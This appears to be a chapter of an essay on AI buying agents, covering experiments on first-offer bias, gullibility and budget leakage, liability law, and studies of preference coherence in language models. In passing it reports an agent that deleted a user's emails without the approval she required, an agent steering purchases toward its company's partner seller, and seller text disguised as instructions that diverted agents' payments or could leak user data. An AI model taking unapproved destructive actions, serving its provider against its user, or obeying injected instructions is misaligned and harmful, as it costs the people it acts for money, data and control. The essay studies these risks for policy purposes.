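The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller open models. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, returning 100 businesses instead of three reduced customers' total gain by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

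Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference when hiring contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

Suppose three suitable restaurants offer a meal for £18, £20 and £22, and their offers arrive in random order. An agent that waits for all three pays £18, while one that always takes the first pays £20 on average. A restaurant that knows this can charge £22 and make sure it replies first. An agent with consistent preferences can still overpay in this way. It would lose very little by waiting a few seconds for the other offers, whereas the kettle buyers had to put effort into comparing shops.

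A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and presenting them together. The order of the offers would probably have little effect on the better models, since GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference between identical restaurants in different positions in search results.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found a similar weakness in negotiations between frontier models, where the final price still depended heavily on the opening offer. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after the model passes a check for first-offer bias, because the choices of an agent that takes whatever comes first don't show what it prefers.

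### Believing what sellers write

Bansal and his co-authors also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. These businesses claimed false credentials or popularity, spread fears about competitors, or included text disguised as an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the strongest false instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two of the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and false instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

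These agents were gullible rather than incoherent, like the buyer of the gilded watch. A law against false credentials might protect them, but the large differences between models suggest that developers can also train models to be less gullible.

Honest persuasion is harder to regulate. In ACES, the label "Overall Pick" raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Trusting "Overall Pick" is reasonable if the shop awards it for quality, but not if the shop sells it. Allouah and his colleagues also had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents. The model invented no features, so a law against lying would not forbid the rewrite. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model.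 Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share with GPT-4.1 by 22 points.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the same weakness by comparing sales-heavy descriptions of software tools with neutral ones. In the earlier experiments, the sales text was also longer and used more words about what the tool could do, so an agent that chose the tool may not have been responding to the praise.

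An agent that represents a customer faithfully can harm her by revealing how much she would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to play both buyers and sellers of headphones. Some buying agents had a description of the customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no budget figure. Others had a maximum budget and strict orders to keep it secret. After each of 720 conversations, another copy of the model read the transcript and guessed the most the customer would pay. When the customer's intended limit was $100 higher, the guess was on average $100 higher if the agent had a description and $21 higher if it had a secret budget. Removing details about the customer's job and lifestyle from the transcripts hardly changed these results, because the agent's questions still revealed what sort of shopper it represented.

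Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, where "coherence" means staying in character. An agent that stayed in character more consistently would reveal more. The seller worked from a price list and could offer only small discounts, so the experiment measured what a seller could learn, not what he could charge. Requiring the same price for everyone would limit the harm, though the seller could still steer a customer toward a more expensive product. Alavi and Nozari tested only Claude Haiku 4.5.

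### The same mistake in every copy

A model's mistake is more profitable to exploit than a person's, because all copies of the model tend to make it. Suppose 100,000 people shop for themselves, and each is prone to one of a hundred different mistakes. A seller spends £5,000 designing and testing a web page that exploits one of them. It works on 1,000 people and brings in £2 from each, so he loses £3,000. Now suppose everyone uses a copy of the same agent, which makes only the mistake that the page exploits. The page brings in £200,000, although no buyer is more prone to error than before. Testing is also easier, because the seller can try out hundreds of pages on his own copy of the agent before any customer arrives.

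A shared bias can therefore attract more exploitation than human biases even if it is weaker. Real agents are less uniform than those in the example. Their answers are partly random, and a page designed to exploit GPT-4.1's bias toward the first column would not work on Claude. But a few models may end up doing much of the world's shopping. Amazon has reported that 250 million customers have used its assistant, Rufus.

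Copies are also easier to repair. Buchanan and Foster retrained an open model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and its choices closely matched the target. Correcting the shared mistake in the example would protect all 100,000 customers at once. The correction would be worth up to £200,000 to a developer that had to bear the customers' losses, and much less to one that didn't.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping platform and six sellers that learned from experience how to profit from the same agent. The platform chose how much weight to give quality and sellers' payments when ranking products, while the sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions. The platform and sellers did not communicate and knew nothing about the agent's biases. They repeated whatever had earned them money. The agent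 was a fixed formula with biases based on earlier studies, including ACES, so the simulation did not test any live language model.

Affonso measured consumers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, on an artificial scale. When sellers were honest and the platform ranked by quality, the gain was 0.303. When the platform and sellers both learned, it fell by 37%, to 0.191. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by almost 10%, because better sellers had higher profits to spend on their descriptions and the platform still ranked by quality. The sellers' tactics harmed consumers only when the ranking depended entirely on payments.

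The formula gives position far more weight than price or quality. If all the biases were removed and the other weights stayed the same, the agent would choose almost at random, and its customers would gain only about 0.14, less than they gain with the biased agent that everyone was exploiting. In the simulation, consumers do well mainly because the platform ranks products by quality and the agent picks one near the top. A rule requiring honest rankings would thus make up for the agent's poor judgement. But the agents in ACES responded much more strongly to price than an agent using this formula would, so Affonso's figures probably exaggerate how much real agents depend on the ranking.

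### A rental market with hidden charges

Platforms and sellers may respond to buying agents in ways that also affect people who don't have one. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, studied this in a simulated car-rental market. Each of 200 renters has a day to fit errands around four appointments. The errands need a car, and a renter who fails to get one pays $120 for taxis. Six firms advertise cars for about $70 a day that cost them $80 to provide. Like the hotel that made its money from extras, they recover the difference through charges deep in the contract:

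- A refuelling charge of up to $15, which the renter can avoid only by driving to a petrol station.
- An add-on of up to $12, which the firm selects in advance and which the renter or an assistant can cancel online before a deadline.

All the participants were language models. The renters and their assistants ran on Qwen3.8-27B, and the firms ran on Gemma-4-31B. Both are recent open models, and the study used no commercial ones. In each period, each firm received its accounts and advice from a pricing tool. It could then change its prices, move charges to a less visible part of the contract or make cancelling harder.

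After eight periods without assistants, Huang and Xiao split each market into parallel versions with the same renters and the same random events. In one version, nobody had an assistant. In others, half of the renters had one, and firms were either free to respond or required to keep their existing terms. A tenth of the renters had no assistant in any version. Before seeing any outcomes, Huang and Xiao registered their measures, sample sizes, rules for interpreting the results, and a forecast from a simpler simulation.

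Renters cancelled the add-on in time on 36% of rentals without an assistant and on 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them. An assistant that could only give advice and set reminders raised the rate to 93%, so most of the improvement came from having a definite plan. About one in six renters without an assistant ended the day without a car, compared with almost none of those with an assistant. Assistants could not refuel the car, and renters who had one refuelled slightly less often than those who did not.

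The renters' problem resembles Ben's because they read about a charge and then failed to act. But Huang and Xiao didn't test whether the renters' preferences reversed as the deadline approached, so the failure to act is evidence of poor follow-through but not necessarily of incoherence.

While the firms kept their old terms, assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. Once the firms could respond, the saving fell to $8.70, with $5.00 from lower bills and $3.70 from avoiding taxis. The firms recovered roughly half of their lost fee income by raising the daily rate by $4.40. They also reduced the hidden charges.

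Renters who never had an assistant also faced the higher rate, and were forecast to pay $3.60 a day more overall. In the main results they paid $0.38 more, with a 95% confidence interval from about −$0.60 to $1.30, so there was no detectable burden. That conclusion is less secure than it looks because it depends on twenty markets beyond the ten that Huang and Xiao originally registered, and the paper includes those twenty in its results but elsewhere describes them as still running. In the ten registered markets, these renters paid $1.71 more, and the interval just excluded zero.

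Firms had one very effective defence, which was to make renters cancel by phone. Timely cancellation by renters with an assistant then fell to 13%. Firms in the main experiment seldom tried this, but real subscription companies have long required customers to call. A law requiring a cancel button would therefore make assistants more useful, and it would help people who have one more than people who would forget to press the button.

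### When a pricing tool set the charges

A rule that removes hidden charges should have the opposite effect, because it leaves an assistant with less to do. Huang and Xiao tested something close to this in six of their markets. They told the firms that the pricing tool would set the charges, but left them some freedom over the daily rate. The tool based its advice on how many renters were paying each charge, and it mostly stopped recommending charges that renters had learned to avoid. With assistants in the market, the share of cases in which a firm imposed no hidden charges rose from 19% to 89%.

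| Average over the whole run | Firms set the charges | Pricing tool set the charges |
|---|---|---|
| Daily spending without assistants | $101.30 | $99.80 |
| Daily spending with an assistant | $90.90 | $94.70 |
| Value of the assistant | $10.40 | $5.10 |

The assistant's value fell by about half, from $10.40 to $5.10 a day. This is the most direct evidence so far that a market rule can substitute for a buyer's own competence. The lower value also gives renters less reason to get an assistant and developers less reason to improve it.

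But the table also shows that the rule did not give every renter the savings the assistant had provided. Renters without assistants saved only $1.50 a day under the rule, while those with assistants paid $3.80 more, presumably because there were fewer charges left to avoid and more of the cost was in the daily rate. The fall in the assistant's value therefore came more from its users paying more than from other renters paying less.

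The estimated fall of $5.30 is also imprecise, with a margin of error of $4.20 either way. In the final eight periods, which Huang and Xiao had chosen in advance as their main measure, the assistant's value fell from $7.50 to $4.70, and the margin of error was larger than the fall. The effect may have faded as the firms adjusted, or six markets may have been too few to detect it. Because the experiment compared having an assistant with having none, it did not test whether hidden charges make it worthwhile to give an assistant more coherent preferences.

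The simulated renters read a contract's terms on 82.5% of days, whereas between 0.1% and 1% of real online shoppers open the small print, and this difference could change the results. The renters failed a check that Huang and Xiao had registered for this, so the researchers used a fallback plan that limits their conclusions to people who read carefully and then don't act. Real renters are more likely to be unaware of the charge, so an assistant might help them more by telling them about it.

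Real people might not forget to book a car as often as these renters did, and more than two-fifths of the saving that remained after the firms responded came from renters who would otherwise have needed a $120 taxi. Huang and Xiao also tested renters who followed simple rules and never read the terms. In those markets, about half of the firms obstructed cancellation, and people without assistants paid an estimated $5.60 a day more, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

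## Who pays when an AI agent is exploited

If Tara's buying agent pays £2 to swap a red stapler for a blue one and back again, she is £2 poorer and the agent has lost nothing. Buchanan and Foster point out that a trader who exploits any model with cyclic preferences takes wealth from the person the model acts for. Ann could learn from a money pump because the preferences and the money were both hers. Tara can't retrain the model that lost her money, and the developer, who can, may never bear any of the loss.

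Protection can therefore have opposite effects on people and on AI agents. Maya took less care once her bank refunded her losses. If the developer had to refund Tara's losses, it would have more reason to improve the agent, because it would bear a larger share of them. A refund from her bank would weaken the developer's incentive, because Tara would have less reason to complain or switch to a rival's agent.

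According to The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026), AI companies, payment networks and retailers such as Walmart, Amazon and Target already offer shopping tools and agent modes, and are racing to move from recommending products to automating the purchase.

### Losses that stay with the user

Suppose Tara asks her agent for one printer cartridge and it orders ten. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can make a binding contract even if nobody reviews what it does. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds such contracts, provided the law attributes the software's action to the person the contract would bind.

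The model law does let people escape some mistakes. If Tara typed 10 instead of 1 while ordering from a shop's automated system, and the system gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the cartridges unused. But this provision covers a person's own error when using somebody else's software, so it doesn't clearly help Tara if her own software makes the error. General contract law might still release her if the shop knew or should have known that the order was a mistake, but that would be hard to show for ten cartridges.

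In the EU, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online sellers to let buyers find and correct input errors before they order. An agent that hasn't detected its error will click through the correction page. Tara would do better to use the 14-day right of withdrawal, which doesn't depend on a mistake and should apply whether she or her agent chose the goods.

According to Smith, Wu and King's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford University policy brief, American law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. The agent itself therefore owes Tara nothing, and it has no money to compensate her. Smith and colleagues also doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind the agent without new legislation, because agency law requires a client to have direct control over whoever acts for her.

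If Tara bears the loss, she can lower the agent's spending limit, try another agent or go back to shopping for herself. These all change how much she delegates without changing the model's preferences.

### What the deployer answers for

British law puts more of the responsibility on the company that offers the agent. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers and pay a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

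Most of the guidance concerns agents that deal with a business's own customers, for example by processing refunds. But one of its examples is a comparison service whose agent asks people what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service has to say how much of the market it searched and disclose any links with suppliers. If the agent keeps recommending deals that don't match the customer's criteria, the CMA tells the business to refine the prompts and workflows quickly.

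Rewriting a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model, and a deployer that rents its model from another company may be unable to retrain it. But rewriting the prompt won't always work. Telling the agents in ACES to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference. A deployer with that problem would have to check the agent's choices with separate software, find another model or persuade the developer to act.

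Consumer law also doesn't make the deployer pay for every bad bargain. If an agent misleads Tara about a deal, its deployer is probably in breach, but the deployer may not be in breach if the agent pays 3% too much because it favours the top row. British law requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill. If every agent on the market favours the top row, a court might decide that this one met the usual standard, just as it might excuse a financial adviser for recommending expensive funds if other advisers did the same.

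The law is less settled for an agent that in effect belongs to the consumer. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper that the CMA published on the same day as its guidance, describes a hypothetical personal agent that switches energy suppliers, cancels subscriptions and makes purchases. It distinguishes the risk that an agent isn't a "faithful servant" from the risk that a faithful agent makes errors. Its suggested safeguards include confirmation before high-risk actions, strong audit logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. These are illustrations, and the paper doesn't address how a court would divide a loss.

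Someone who runs a free open-source agent on their own computer may have no deployer to hold responsible and no obvious company to ask for a refund. In February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta reported that one such agent, OpenClaw, had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

A deployer may also profit from its agent's bad choices. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

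Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a similar duty on developers and deployers, starting with finance and healthcare. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users toward their own products in ways that materially harmed the users. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out its instructions, unless the user agreed to more. They would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

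Placing the duty on both kinds of company avoids the need to find a single culprit. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape how a model behaves. But lawsuits alone would put little pressure on any of them. Smith and her co-authors note that users usually can't see that an agent has steered them, and that each loss is typically too small to sue over. They propose that companies also report serious incidents to the FTC.

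In *Consumer Agents* (2026), the law professor Rory Van Loo argues that American consumer law has focused since the 1930s on policing sellers and has neglected third parties who could help buyers. He wants lawmakers to remove the barriers that keep helpful software out of markets, and then make sure the software is trustworthy, in some cases by imposing a fiduciary duty. This higher standard may be necessary because people can trust an agent too much or be unable to judge its performance.

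Loyalty is different from coherence, however. An agent that always buys from whichever seller pays the highest commission has coherent preferences. A duty of loyalty gives the agent's company a reason to change the agent's aims, but an agent that aims only to serve Tara may still favour the top row.

A loyal agent may also have to choose between carrying out a task faithfully and staying within the task's scope. Suppose Tara tells her agent to find the cheapest cartridge at three approved shops, and it sees a better price at a fourth. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of tests based on 47 scenarios, found a tension between these two parts of an agent's duty.

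### One correction for a million copies

Suppose a million people use copies of one model, and its inconsistencies cost each of them £80 a year, the amount Maya stood to lose if she didn't read the terms of offers. Retraining the model to remove the inconsistencies would cost £5 million. The formula for coherence pressure becomes

Yearly pressure on the developer = 1,000,000 × £80 × b

where b is the developer's share of the losses. At 6.25%, the pressure is £5 million, and the correction pays for itself within a year. Maya had to bear 37.5% of the same loss before reading was worth her time, because her effort protected only one person. The developer's correction serves every copy at a cost of £5 each.

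With 100,000 users, the developer would have to bear 62.5% of the losses for the correction to pay for itself in the first year. With fewer than 62,500 users, it wouldn't pay for itself that soon even if the developer bore all the losses. If the correction lasted four years, the required share would be a quarter as large. But it may not last that long, because a new version of a model can bring a new bias, as when Gemini's preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top one.

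Even without any law, the developer may bear 6.25% of the losses through cancelled subscriptions. If 5% of users cancel subscriptions worth £100 a year each, the developer loses £5 million. This depends on users noticing their losses and blaming the model.

A model's developer is most directly liable when it also offers the agent. Otherwise, the deployer has to pass the loss back to the developer through their contract or by threatening to switch suppliers. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive is due to make software companies liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. But it covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so Tara couldn't use it to recover the price of an unwanted stapler.

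### Payment firms and shopping platforms

US federal law already requires credit card companies to let buyers dispute a charge, for instance when goods are defective. Van Loo notes that the company must then investigate and may withhold payment from the seller in the meantime. This should help Tara if her agent buys a broken stapler, but not if it pays too much for one that works, because overpaying isn't grounds for a dispute.

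Tara may have less protection when her agent makes a bank transfer. American limits on a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers generally don't cover transfers by someone she gave access to her account, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If the law treats Tara's agent like such a person, she bears the loss. Britain's refund rule may not cover a payment either if the fraudster deceived only her agent.

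In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced programmes in which an AI agent pays with its own token, a substitute for the card number that can carry limits on its use. The token can help show what the cardholder allowed, but it doesn't settle who should pay when the agent stays within its limits and chooses badly.

An agent without its own identity logs in with its user's credentials, so the bank or shop can't tell the agent from the user. Smith and colleagues want technical standards that would let a bank check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. The bank could then refuse a £500 order from an agent with permission to spend £50. This would reduce L, the size of each loss, without changing the model.

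A shopping platform could protect agents by removing dishonest listings and ranking products by quality, or it could block them. Van Loo reports that Amazon and other companies are successfully using lawsuits and technical barriers against customers who shop with AI agents. Making platforms pay for agents' mistakes might give them another reason to block agents, which would prevent those mistakes but also deprive customers of the agents' help.

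### Taking the money back from the exploiter

If sellers have to return whatever they gain from an agent's inconsistencies, they have no reason to look for them. Fewer sellers try to exploit the agent, nobody needs a refund, and the developer gains nothing by retraining the model. This is the clearest case of protection weakening coherence pressure, because it removes the loss instead of moving it to a company that could change the agent.

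The law has trouble doing this when the seller manipulates software. In *Custobots and consumer law*, Malloch and Rust (2026) ask whether two tests in British law, the "average consumer" and the "transactional decision", will still be appropriate when agents shop for people. Under these tests, a court considers, roughly, whether a practice would lead an ordinary person to make a purchase or similar decision she would not otherwise have made. Suppose a seller uses text that people can't see to instruct agents to buy his kettle. The text would not affect an ordinary shopper. A court might reasonably treat the agent's purchase as Tara's decision, but nobody wrote the tests for such cases.

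Other tactics, such as making the first offer or rewriting an accurate description to suit a particular model, are harder to forbid because they involve no lie. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026), UK and EU regulators have been setting out how existing rules may apply to agents. Their work is likely to do more about deception than about tactics like these.

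### Cheaper fixes than coherence

Even a developer that bears a large share of the losses may leave the model's preferences unchanged. It could instead require Tara's confirmation for larger purchases, cap the agent's monthly spending and restrict it to approved sellers. Suppose these controls cost the developer £500,000 and prevent 90% of the losses, but take up £10 worth of each user's time a year. The developer bears a quarter of the remaining losses.

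| | No change | Controls | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining losses | £80m | £8m | £0 |
| Developer's spending | £0 | £0.5m | £5m |
| Users' time | £0 | £10m | £0 |
| Total cost to everyone | £80m | £18.5m | £5m |
| Cost to the developer | £20m | £2.5m | £5m |

The developer chooses the controls, although retraining would cost £13.5 million less in total. It would prefer retraining only if it bore more than 56.25% of the losses, nine times the share that was enough when retraining was the only option. The developer prefers the controls partly because it doesn't pay for the users' time.

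Real companies seem to be relying on controls so far. The CMA's research paper describes most current uses of AI agents as bounded and cautious, with agents that have limited authority to act for consumers and often refer decisions to a human. But controls become a nuisance as people delegate more. Smith and colleagues reject a general requirement for human approval because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If Tara would pay £10 a year to avoid the interruptions, a rival could attract her with a model that needs less supervision, again giving developers a reason to correct the model itself.

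### Losses that protection does not reach

Some exploiters, such as criminals abroad, are beyond the law's reach, and they can attack an agent as easily as a person. One risk that Smith and colleagues describe is that hidden instructions could make an agent leak its user's data. A refund can't retrieve that data. Most such attacks work by deceiving the agent or taking control of it, so more coherent preferences wouldn't stop them. They therefore add more pressure to make agents secure than to make them coherent.

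Speed is a problem even for exploitation in the narrow sense. Suppose a trading program gains 1p each time it leads Tara's agent through a swap and completes ten swaps a second. It would take £360 an hour, and a 14-day cooling-off period is useless if the trader has disappeared by that evening. A £50 spending cap would stop the losses after about eight minutes. A company whose agents buy £1 million of supplies a day couldn't use such a low cap, so it would have more reason to want agents without the inconsistency.

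Other losses have no exploiter. Tara's agent books one hotel, moves her to a second because it is cheaper, to a third because it is nearer the beach, and back to the first because it has better reviews. It pays a £10 cancellation fee each time. The hotels charged fair fees for real cancellations, so there is nobody to sue or deter.

An agent that goes round in circles also wastes computing time. The company that runs it pays for all of that time, and no consumer law will refund it. If the same company developed the model, the developer bears the whole loss (a bearing share of 1). Wasted computation may therefore give developers a steadier reason to remove circular behaviour than money pumps do, at least where an agent works for hours without supervision.

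### Consistency without exploitation

Developers train models to complete tasks and answer questions correctly, and a model that keeps undoing its own work will do badly. Training might therefore make a model's preferences more coherent even if no trader ever exploits it. Researchers have begun to measure this coherence, mostly by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 language models on many pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, asking which outcome in each pair they preferred. A model choosing at random would have cyclic preferences over a quarter of all trios of outcomes, but among the largest models the share was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as expected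 utility requires. No one is known to have run money pumps on these models, so something other than commercial exploitation probably made them more consistent.

The same study found a sign of incoherence over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and a hyperbolic curve fitted the answers better as the models got larger. Suppose a model values money due in *t* months at 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) of its amount. It prefers £105 in thirteen months (worth £45.65 to it today) to £100 in twelve months (worth £45.45). A year later, the £100 is due immediately and the £105, due in a month, is worth £95.45 to the model, so it takes the £100. This is the kind of reversal that cost Ben £60. But the researchers asked only about delays starting from the present, so they didn't show that any model would reverse its choice.

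Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test with some of the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations met this standard across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A model can therefore prefer A to B and an improved A to A, but prefer B to the improved A.

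One small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, but by a more forgiving measure, most of the models' choices moved in the right direction. Small reversals would also be worth little to a trader, as Dana's were once she had nearly corrected her prices. But Ajayi and colleagues report that the models' individual choices were mostly decisive, which suggests that some reversals were large. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested trade-offs designed for AI systems and also found patchy results, with choices changing reliably with the scenario's intensity in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and trade-off type.

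Larger models didn't reliably do better on the harder test. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of cases, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting them reason before answering raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning models complied better with the axioms of rational choice. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Where it helps, developers have gained consistency from something they built to improve problem-solving.

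Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from several consistent rankings inside one model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Random error around a single ranking couldn't explain the cycles they found. A mixture of rankings, in which the model uses one of them for each answer, often predicted the choices better. Majority voting on Alice, Bob and Carol's board produced a cycle in a similar way. If a buying agent works like this, a trader might exploit it more successfully over several separate sessions than in one.

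Results also depend on how researchers pose the questions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and scored above 0.997 for consistency. Dutch adults averaged 0.881 on a similar scale, though with different tasks. In another study, giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

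The test closest to shopping had less encouraging results. For *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), researchers described a person's tastes to six models and asked them to judge flights, apartments and hotels with listed prices on that person's behalf. The models' judgments were persistently inconsistent, particularly between different types of question, much as Dana's choices were inconsistent with her prices.

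Consistent answers may not guide what a model does in other settings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that a single ranking predicted 94% of seven models' choices between outcomes. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, statistically no different from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%. A purchase is a choice between options, so a model's ranking may affect what it buys more than how well it writes, but Zhou and Ackerman didn't test this.

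Developers could also train for consistency directly. Ajayi and her co-authors suggest using their test as a reward signal, and *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalising a model during training when no stable set of preferences could explain its choices. Developers could then correct inconsistencies before traders find them.
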